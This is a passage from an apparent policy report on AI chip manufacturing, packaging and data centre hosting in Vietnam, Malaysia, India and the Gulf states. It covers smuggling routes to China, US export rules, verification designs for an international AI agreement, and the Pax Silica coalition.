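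The fab makes more sense as a training site and a secure source of chips for the army. Vietnamese engineers could learn wafer production without moving abroad, and local designers could test chips nearby. The army could get radar and security chips from a plant it controls, which would protect it from an embargo and make the chips harder to tamper with. The fab could serve these purposes even if it ran half empty and lost money every year.

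State-run fabs have had very different results. Taiwan's first fab was also a government training project, and its engineers later helped to found TSMC, while India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory has not led to a commercial industry. A foreign company taught Taiwan's engineers a working process. Viettel has not named a company that will do the same, and until it does, a result like India's looks more likely.

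### Power, engineers and two great powers

In May and June 2023 a heatwave and low reservoirs caused power cuts across northern Vietnam, including the provinces where Amkor and Hana Micron have their plants. The World Bank estimated the cost at about $1.4 billion. That November, Reuters reported that Intel had shelved an expansion in Vietnam and raised concerns about power supplies and bureaucracy. A fab is far more sensitive to power cuts than a test plant, so Hoa Lac would need a much more reliable supply than most factories in the region.

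Vietnam has about a twentieth as many chip designers as India, and it has no fab where process engineers could have trained. It is better off in packaging. Vietnamese managers hold 95% of the senior posts at Intel's site, and the site's engineers help to introduce new products and write operating standards that Intel uses elsewhere, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'essor des ingénieurs vietnamiens du semi-conducteur sur la scène mondiale*. Kenneth Tse, who heads the site, said the main difficulty was connecting university courses to the needs of production. Intel has agreed to help train about 300 lecturers, according to VNA's *Intel deepens engagement in Vietnam's semiconductor industry*.

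American export rules are a further obstacle. The United States has long placed Vietnam in a group of countries that raise national security concerns, and in October 2023 it began to require licences for AI chips sold to that group. Vietnamese leaders have repeatedly asked for their country to be removed from the group. The rules matter less for a 32 nm fab, since the strictest US controls on chipmaking target much newer nodes. But Viettel belongs to the defence ministry, so officials will have more questions about its orders than about Tata's.

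Vietnam also needs good relations with both the United States and China. In 2024 it sold about $120 billion of goods to the United States, its largest customer, and bought about $144 billion from China, its largest supplier. In 2023 it raised its relations with Washington to the highest diplomatic level, which Beijing already had. A Chinese foundry such as SMIC could in principle teach Viettel a 28 nm process, and Chinese toolmakers could supply some of the equipment. That would quickly end Viettel's search for a partner, but it would alarm Washington, and American companies own Vietnam's two most important packaging plants.

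### Singapore after nearly sixty years

Singapore has few of these problems, and its history gives a rough upper limit for what Vietnam might achieve by mid-century. Foreign companies began assembling chips there in the late 1960s. The government trained engineers, prepared industrial parks with reliable power and water, and courted chipmakers for decades. It now estimates that Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment.

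Singapore also tried to build its own foundry. A state-owned group set up Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the year TSMC opened. Chartered became one of the world's largest foundries, but it won far fewer orders than TSMC and struggled to pay for each new node. It is now part of GlobalFoundries, which stopped pursuing the most advanced nodes for much the same reason.

The logic fabs in Singapore today belong to foreign companies and use mature or slightly newer nodes. Taiwan's UMC has added a $5 billion plant for 22 and 28 nm chips. Vanguard, another Taiwanese company, and NXP are building a $7.8 billion fab for 40 to 130 nm chips, which they expect to reach 55,000 wafers per month in 2029. That is slightly more capacity than Dholera for less money, in a country that already has the engineers and suppliers. But none of these companies has a leading-edge process. TSMC has one, but it has preferred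 to build its most advanced fabs in Taiwan and the United States.

Singapore is closer to the leading edge in memory. Micron makes flash memory there and broke ground in January 2025 on a $7 billion plant to package HBM. If the plant eventually handled half of Micron's HBM, Singapore would package about 9% of the world's supply. Rivals able to expand output by 10% would have just enough capacity to replace that, but they could replace almost none of it while HBM is sold out. Singapore may therefore become hard to replace at about the same time as Intel's complex in Penang. The memory wafers would still come from abroad, mainly from Micron's fabs in Taiwan and Japan, and Micron would still decide where to package them.

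### The Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia

The Philippines has assembled chips since the 1970s, and Texas Instruments and Amkor both have large plants there. It is now planning an American-backed economic security zone on about 4,000 acres of Luzon, its main island. The zone may attract companies that want to move factories out of China, but no chipmaker appears to have committed to building a fab or an AI packaging plant there. Like Singapore, the Philippines has joined Pax Silica.

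Thailand has firmer projects. Infineon began building a plant near Bangkok in January 2025 to assemble power modules. A venture between the Thai companies Hana Microelectronics and PTT has planned a fab for silicon carbide power chips, costing about $330 million. Indonesia has an Infineon assembly plant on Batam but no committed commercial fab. Power chips from these plants could end up in data centres, but several other companies make similar ones.

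### Could the world do without Vietnam?

Vietnam is easy to replace today and will probably remain so through 2028. In their 2024 supply chain study, Varadarajan and colleagues expected Vietnam's share of the world's assembly and test capacity to grow from 1% in 2022 to 8–9% in 2032. At a steady pace, it would have about 5% in 2028, and rivals would need to grow by about 5% to replace it. Its share of AI processor packaging would be close to zero.

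Intel appears able to move the work easily. In April 2025 it told customers that it would start making some desktop processors in Vietnam and that they should be ready to receive them by the end of June (Intel, 2025), though it must have spent months testing the new line beforehand. In another notice, Intel describes its plants in China, Malaysia and Vietnam as equivalent for certain processors, so a customer may receive the same chip from any of them. Vietnam gained from Intel's closure in Costa Rica (IntelliNews, *Intel pulls back from Costa Rica in fresh blow to manufacturing hub*, 2025), and another such decision could take the work away. A sudden closure of Intel's largest site would still delay the general-purpose processors for some AI servers, because the other sites may not have enough idle machines.

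Vietnam could become harder to replace between 2029 and 2035. If it reaches 9% of the world's capacity, rivals that can expand by 10% could only just make up for its loss. But most of the lost work would be ordinary packaging, which other countries could take over fairly quickly. Viettel's fab would add almost nothing to Vietnam's importance even if it ran perfectly.

A foreign company could change this by bringing AI work to Vietnam. Amkor has the site in Bac Ninh, and Samsung, which already has huge phone factories in the country, is planning a chip-testing plant there. If Samsung tested a third of its HBM in Vietnam, 11% of the world's supply would pass through the country. Losing that supply would leave a small gap even after rivals expanded by 10%. Neither company has announced plans to do AI work there, and Samsung could move the testing back to South Korea if it kept spare machines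 at home.

Vietnam might have a second fab after 2035, and its strategy calls for a third by 2050. If reaching the leading edge takes about twenty years from Viettel's first wafers, Vietnam would get there around 2050, provided it keeps paying for new nodes. Viettel's own products don't need such nodes, so most of the money would have to come from the government or a foreign chipmaker. Industry sources told Reuters that Vietnam has so far failed to attract one.

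## What would an AI agreement need from countries that only assemble chips or host data centres?

Few of the newcomers' plants are likely to be hard to replace by the end of 2028. The exceptions are Intel's complex in Penang and perhaps Micron's memory packaging in Singapore. An AI agreement could therefore start without most of these countries' chips. It might still need their consent, because only the local government can lawfully have customs officers open a crate, let inspectors into a data centre or order it to shut down.

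An agreement can need a country's consent even if it doesn't need the country's chips. Plants elsewhere could expand if Malaysia stopped packaging chips, but only Malaysia could admit inspectors to its own sites. The effect of a refusal would depend on how many chips were in the country, and each of these countries still has a small share of the world's total.

### How many AI chips do they host?

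Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Stanford University's AI institute HAI (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 processors), growing 3.3 times a year. Sales of new capacity have grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If 17.1 million was the total at the end of 2025, either rate gives roughly 50 million at the end of 2026.

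| Place | Running or nearly ready | Planned | Main owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi campus, in commissioning | 1 GW in the first phase, 5 GW in all | G42, with OpenAI and Oracle |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.1 MW in Humain's Nvidia cloud | 1.9 GW by 2030, up to 6.6 GW by 2034 | Humain, with xAI and Amazon |
| India | About 1.5 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2025 | Several sites of about 1 GW or more | Reliance, Google, Tata, Yotta |
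| Johor (Malaysia) | About 580 MW of data centres of all kinds in mid-2025 | Roughly ten times as much | AirTrunk, YTL, DayOne, Microsoft and others |

The rows for India and Johor include buildings that handle email, video and banking, so they overstate AI capacity.

The Abu Dhabi campus, the largest of these projects, would be the biggest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the $30 billion first phase, Stargate UAE. G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished the first two buildings and begun commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj,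 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

A finished building may still be mostly empty. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Humain's latest order covers about 27,000 processors and up to 84 MW, or 3.1 kilowatts each including cooling. At that rate 35,000 chips would need roughly 109 MW, so G42's approval would fill just over half of the two new buildings. Later approvals or the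 American partners' own chips would have to fill the rest.

A Blackwell Ultra, the newest kind of Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the two approvals together come to 175,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.35% of the world's total at the end of 2026. A full gigawatt of the same chips in Abu Dhabi would be about 1.6% of that total, and a smaller share of the world's total by the time it opened.

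Humain plans far more capacity than it now runs. Its Nvidia cloud launched this autumn with 1.1 MW running and 35.1 MW due by 2027, according to Sharikat Mubasher. Middle East AI News gives the company's 2030 target as 1.9 GW, which is about 1,700 times the capacity at launch. In September Humain and the developer DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). Much of the capacity will serve foreign customers. An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of the latest order, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI plans a site of at least 500 MW, starting with about 18,000 processors, and Amazon will itself run other chips in the kingdom, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI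 Infrastructure*.

Several companies are building AI data centres in India, rather than a single national champion like G42. The conglomerate Reliance said in February 2026 that the first 120 MW of a multi-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, would open in the second half of the year. Google is spending $15 billion over five years on a site of about 1 GW at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel. Tata plans 100 MW of capacity for OpenAI, with room to grow to 1 GW. The government has arranged cheap access to a pool of about 38,000 privately owned processors, and Yotta, one of the owners, has ordered some 20,000 Blackwell Ultras. India may well have more AI chips in use than Saudi Arabia does.

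The data centre industry in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, grew because neighbouring Singapore ran short of land and power for data centres. Its operators are Australian, Malaysian, American and Singaporean, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance have been among the largest customers. Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips there, and the Malaysian government doesn't seem to have one.

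### Who controls a chip after delivery?

Having a company's headquarters or buildings in its country is not enough to give a government control over a data centre or a chip plant, as Liu and Turobov (2026) also argue in *AI supply chain country report*. At least four parties have some control over a hosted AI chip.

| Party | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Refuse new chips and parts, set conditions for them | Enter the building without the host's consent |
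| Operator | Lock users out, wipe data, shut machines down from abroad | Keep the host's police out |
| Remote customer | Run programs from anywhere | Continue once the operator cuts access |
| Host government | Admit inspectors, cut the power, seize the machines | Make replacements |

Washington exercises control first through export licences. Pietsch writes that the approvals for G42 and Humain depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that Commerce officials monitor compliance. The UAE also accepted political terms in return for chips, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

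An export licence covers where a chip goes, but the customer can be in another country. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used from abroad by anyone with an account. Some customers bring their data in person. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia servers there and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

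The suppliers could also exert control by withholding spare parts, but this would work more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would develop a fault each year, though a restart fixes many such faults. A host without spare parts would probably still have three quarters of its chips working after three years.

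### What could a host do by seizing chips?

If a government seized a data centre with 35,000 Blackwell Ultra processors by force, the foreign operator would probably notice within minutes and revoke passwords and encryption keys, making the models and data inside useless to the host. But the host could still use the processors. Nvidia's basic software is free to download, and a competent team could probably have much of the site working again within weeks.

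A seizure would put little pressure on other countries. The world would lose about 0.2% of its computing power, and the host would get no more chips. If world capacity keeps growing by 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, the host's share will also be 16 to 36 times smaller after three years, even if every chip still works.

An AI agreement would change this calculation, because it would slow or stop the growth that makes seized chips obsolete. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and a run might achieve 40% of that. The seized chips, worth about 88,000 H100s, would then do

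88,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹

operations a second and pass the treaty's limit in about eight hours. In a week they could do as much training as GPT-4 is thought to have needed, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. So a stock of chips that hardly counts in an open race could be large enough to break an agreement.

The host would still need people who can train advanced models, and they would have to work in buildings at known locations. Other states would have months to threaten, negotiate or bomb. The danger is greater if the chips disappear quietly, a few racks at a time, so most proposed agreements focus more on counting chips than on guarding buildings.

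### What the Iranian attacks did

In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

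Six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising its plans. The first phase will go ahead with better protection, but the other 4 GW will probably go to several sites around the country instead of one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, underground halls, and mountain caverns for the most sensitive military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

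Customers have good reason to want data centres dispersed and built underground, but this would make inspection harder. Inspectors could watch one large campus from a permanent office and check its power use from outside. For a dozen sites they would need more staff and more permissions, and satellites can't see much of a hall inside a mountain. A government is also unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a cavern that holds its military data.

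War also makes chips harder to count. If a missile hits a hall with 5,000 processors and the host reports them all destroyed, inspectors need the wreckage, or at least the serial numbers, to be sure that nobody removed 500 of them. An international register of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets. The UAE had reason to keep its site secret, and after this war Gulf governments will probably ask for registers that only a few inspectors can read.

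Hosting in the Gulf is therefore riskier than it looked in 2025, though this has little effect on the world's supply of computing power. Epoch AI judged in April that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI data centre construction, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment.

### How chips reach China through other countries

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

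Malaysia appears to be one of the main routes for smuggling AI chips into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 of these chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. But if there were no smuggling, innocent explanations would have to account for most of the imports China recorded.

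The documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment, at about $268,000, was worth less than one such server. A customs officer would be looking for something the size of a large suitcase. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, which bought $4.6 billion worth of the hardware from 2022 to 2025. Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but buying chips for a data centre outside China was legal for most of that time.

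There is less public evidence about the Gulf. The United States began requiring licences for AI chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023, partly because it feared China would get them. Dubai's traders have re-exported many restricted goods to Russia, so a similar route for chips to China is plausible, but there is no published estimate for the Gulf like the one for Malaysia.

In March 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2025). Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The rule has had some effect. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers being shipped from one Asian country to another and labelled in their papers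 as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). That seizure was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS traced combined.

Malaysia checks chip exports but lacks a good record of imports. On 1 December Johari, the trade minister, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce American controls because they didn't know who the customers were. He asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An import register would be cheap and help Malaysia under almost any future rules, including those of an AI agreement. The government said in November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips.

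### What American rules require now

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes.

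Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could use roughly 760 of them before the rule applied. A business could run on that many chips, but they would be far too few to train a leading model quickly.

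Exporters also need a licence for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, in which case they only have to report the sale. The rule restores similar requirements for older groups of countries that include the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. India appears to be in none of these groups, so its data centres can buy freely as long as they don't serve large Chinese customers.

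Under a separate part of the rule, the fab and the packaging contractor must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip if Washington has not approved the designer that ordered it. They can rebut this by showing, for example, that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one, but the new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. So American law already uses packaging companies as a kind of inspector, and some of their plants are in Malaysia and Vietnam.

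박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's existing and future data centres. The exemption for American companies may soften this drop by shifting business to them. That shift would also increase Washington's control, because more of the region's chips would belong to companies it can regulate at home.

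### What published designs ask of these countries

Designs for an AI agreement differ mainly in how much they rely on inspectors and how much on the chips themselves. The table compares the draft by Scher and colleagues with the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which borrows from nuclear safeguards, and with a technical scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023.

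| | Scher and colleagues | Nuclear-style safeguards | Shavit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host states | Declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, keep it in a monitored building, admit inspectors | Accept inspection in return for chips | Let inspectors check a sample of chips and the records of training runs |
| Assembly states | Let inspectors follow every AI chip out of the plant | Supply only states that accept safeguards | Record each chip's identity and first owner |
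| Transit states | Stop AI chips going to non-members | Enforce the same export rules | Report changes of owner to a register |

Scher and colleagues ask the most of these countries. Their threshold for registration is 16 H100s, which fit into two servers and use about as much power as a dozen or so homes, so a member would have to find and register clusters in universities and small companies as well as at Jamnagar or Abu Dhabi. Nobody could find the small clusters from satellite pictures or electricity bills. Inspectors would depend on sales records, and Malaysia's trouble with its importers suggests that these can be poor.

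Shavit's scheme focuses less on buildings and more on technology. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The owner would keep records that let inspectors confirm how the model was trained, without publishing the model. This works only if inspectors know of nearly all chips, so Shavit also wants a register that tracks them from the factory.

How many chips inspectors must check depends on the size of the theft they want to catch. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance that they discover a gap is about

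1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a data centre with 35,000 chips, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of discovering that 350 are missing. But if the agreement's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, seven Blackwell Ultras are enough to exceed it. Inspectors would have to check about 12,000 chips, a third of the site, to have a 95% chance of noticing that seven were missing. A threshold of a few hundred chips would make a host's obligations far easier to verify, but would let small clusters go unnoticed.

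Inspectors could do some of this counting remotely by checking where chips are. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes no more than five milliseconds to go from a trusted server in Johor to a chip and back, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen. The check needs secure software on the chip and an internet connection. An owner could disconnect the chip, but inspectors would see that it had stopped responding and know where to look.

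The main risk at packaging plants is that workers could record working chips as faulty and sell them. If the Penang plant reached the equivalent of 12,000 wafers a month, the low end of what Intel's spending might buy, and each wafer yielded 16 large AI packages, it would make 192,000 packages a month. Diverting 1% of them this way would remove about 1,900 a month. Inspectors would therefore have to match the processors arriving from the fab with the packages leaving the plant, and watch rejects being destroyed. Most of India's and Vietnam's current packaging plants wouldn't need these checks, because they don't join processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under an agreement, they would only need to announce any plan to start.

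### Should these countries join at the start?

The case for early membership is that any country outside an agreement could be used to evade it. A company that can't train a large model at home could rent chips in Johor, and a smuggler could choose the port with the fewest checks. New members would also accept inspections more readily while their data centres are small. Abu Dhabi has two finished buildings today and may have sites across the country by 2030, some of them underground.

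Early membership might even suit governments that want to stay neutral. Under purely American controls, every Malaysian inspection looks like a favour to the United States. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead together, so Malaysia could enforce the agreement's rules without choosing between its two largest partners.

On the other hand, each additional member makes an agreement slower to conclude. Malaysia signed its trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 and still hasn't ratified it. A government that knows its consent is needed can also ask for something in return. The Gulf states would most likely ask for more chips, which would be awkward to grant in an agreement meant to limit AI.

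Secrets are also harder to keep with more members. Briefing a dozen governments on a coming limit gives all of them, and the companies they favour, time to buy and hide chips. The current shortage limits this hoarding, since Nvidia has few chips to spare for a sudden order of 50,000. Inspection reports contain the locations of data centres and clues about how companies train their models, and each new member adds officials who could leak them.

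A reasonable compromise is to let the chokepoint suppliers and the countries with the most chips negotiate the limits, and to offer the other countries a short standard protocol on the same day. A host would register imports, admit inspectors and check exports. In return it would keep its access to chips, but it would have no veto over the limits. Some governments would resent this, as many resented the nuclear treaties, but losing its chip supply would hurt a host much more than inspections would.

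### Could suppliers' licences do the job instead?

The core members could also leave host countries out of the agreement and put the same duties into export licences. A licence could require the buyer to register each chip, keep its location software running, admit inspectors and refuse certain customers. Washington already imposes some of these duties on G42 and Humain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips (CNAS, 2026). Hosts also have no good alternative supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

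Licences are quick to issue and bind companies in countries that would never sign a treaty, but they depend on one government's continued interest. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide, in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before enforcement began, but formally repealed it only in the rule of November 2026. China would be unlikely to trust American officials to decide alone whether a site in Abu Dhabi was complying, particularly when American companies get easier terms. If China were a member, the agreement's own inspectors would have to check sites, and the licences would have to give them access.

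Licences also work best on countries that want more chips next year. If an agreement held AI computing power at a fixed level, existing chips would stay useful for much longer, and hosts would need only replacements. The threat to withhold new chips would then lose much of its force within a few years. So licences could secure access for inspectors at the start, but the core members should use that time to obtain the hosts' lasting consent.

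## Why has a US-led chip coalition already admitted India and Gulf states?

Several of these countries have joined a chip coalition, though no AI agreement exists yet for them to join. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India and the Philippines signed up to Pax Silica between January and April 2026, after the US State Department launched it in December 2025. None of the four makes AI chips, but the State Department wanted their money, energy, engineers and markets for American AI, and signing obliged them to do almost nothing.

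### Who has signed?

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, and Taiwan, Canada and the European Union were among the guests. Some early accounts count those who attended as members, so published membership lists differ.

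Qatar and the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026. Varghese's *Major move* counted the UAE as the ninth signatory. India signed on 20 February, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. Its accession was not very surprising, but Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had not expected it so soon. The Philippines joined in April. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and ten countries joined that week. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counted 25 signatories by August, and the total had reportedly reached 27 by November.

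Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Vietnam appear to be outside the coalition. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, June) does not list them among the members, and *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (Free Press Journal, November) does not list them among the newer ones. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched the coalition, held a first round of talks with Saudi officials in January but would not say whether Washington planned to invite Saudi Arabia.

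Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but doesn't seem to have signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the group as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF counts 25 signatories, which matches the 24 countries and the EU without Taiwan. Pax Silica began without the signatures of the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are home to ASML and TSMC, the two companies that AI chips depend on most. The Netherlands had signed by late June.

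### What does the declaration commit them to?

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. Its signatories "seek", "encourage", "support" and "intend" cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. It sets up no secretariat, inspections or penalties, and contains no licensing terms or chip quotas. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that neither creates nor dismantles any policy instrument.

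In two passages that come close to a bargain, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Because each government enforces its own policies, a member with weak export controls can keep them.

American policy in 2026 shows that a promise of access to AI models and chips guarantees little by itself. In June the Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which on its face included citizens of every Pax Silica partner. The licence rule of 19 November treats Singapore, a founding member, no better than Malaysia, which has not joined. Exports of AI chips to the UAE, a member, and Saudi Arabia, a non-member, need licences too. Exports to India appear not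 to need them, but membership is unlikely to be the reason, because Singapore and the UAE are also members.

### The two later declarations

In June and November, Pax Silica produced two more texts, which news reports sometimes confuse with the first.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 December 2025 | 25 June 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
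| Signatories | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 10 |
| Subject | Supply chains for AI | Growth and investment in AI | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure |
| Planned action | Cooperation in general terms | Joint research, data centres, exports | Five working groups, a joint list of technologies |
| Limits on AI development | None | None | None reported |

At least ten governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* without joining Pax Silica. In it, they support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to expand access to computing power, invest in data centres and perhaps export AI systems together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. This slightly overstates the text, which never mentions strict regulation and expresses only a "desire" to pursue a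 pro-innovation approach. A signatory could later accept limits on AI without breaking a promise. But Helberg made the purpose clear when he said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). They will draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection. The signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, so the three newcomers joined this smaller group before Germany or the Netherlands. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

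Members' duties are still light. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the governments proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, but did not settle how to carry out any of this. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The joint list could matter more in time. If the ten governments agree that a machine or chip is sensitive, each can add it to its own export controls. If all ten did so, a buyer refused by one would be refused by the others too.

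### What did the newcomers bring?

Helberg explained the strategy in January at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He argued that to win the AI race, the United States must make the best technology, secure its supply chains and ensure that American-led systems become "the global default". A country that makes no chips can help with the third goal by buying, hosting or funding American systems.

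The Elcano Royal Institute explained the choice of first members differently. It argued that Washington wanted countries at the technological frontier and had left out India, Malaysia and Vietnam because they had no frontier capability at any critical stage of the supply chain. It also reported that American officials compared the group to the G7. But India joined soon afterwards, though its industry had not changed since Elcano wrote. Either frontier capability was never a requirement for membership, or Washington dropped that requirement within about ten weeks.

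The table sets what each newcomer brought against the test of whether other suppliers could replace it in time.

| Country | Joined | Main contributions | Result on the replaceability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | January 2026 | Gas, helium, investment funds | A third of the world's helium, but fabs kept running without it in 2026 |
| UAE | January 2026 | Capital, energy, data centre sites, distance from China | No commercial fab; majority owner of a foundry with 3% of contract chipmaking |
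| India | February 2026 | Engineers, a large market, distance from China | Under 3% of world packaging even when its plants are full; its chip designers are much harder to replace |
| Philippines | April 2026 | Land, assembly workers, minerals | Mostly ordinary packaging, which others could take over |

The Gulf states' money matters because the United States has put up so little. In March the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, about 1% of the cost of one leading-edge fab. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund, raised about seven times as much in May by selling a small part of its stake in GlobalFoundries. Washington hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will supply the rest, and Bean names Mubadala, Singapore's Temasek and Japan's SoftBank as proposed investors.

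The UAE also offered a political commitment. Elcano counts it among the countries that have taken clear steps to separate from China in return for being included. When the UAE signed, the State Department called it "an indispensable partner", citing its role in energy, investment and technology. That description makes sense if the aim is to build more data centres, but it is hard to reconcile with the UAE's part in chipmaking.

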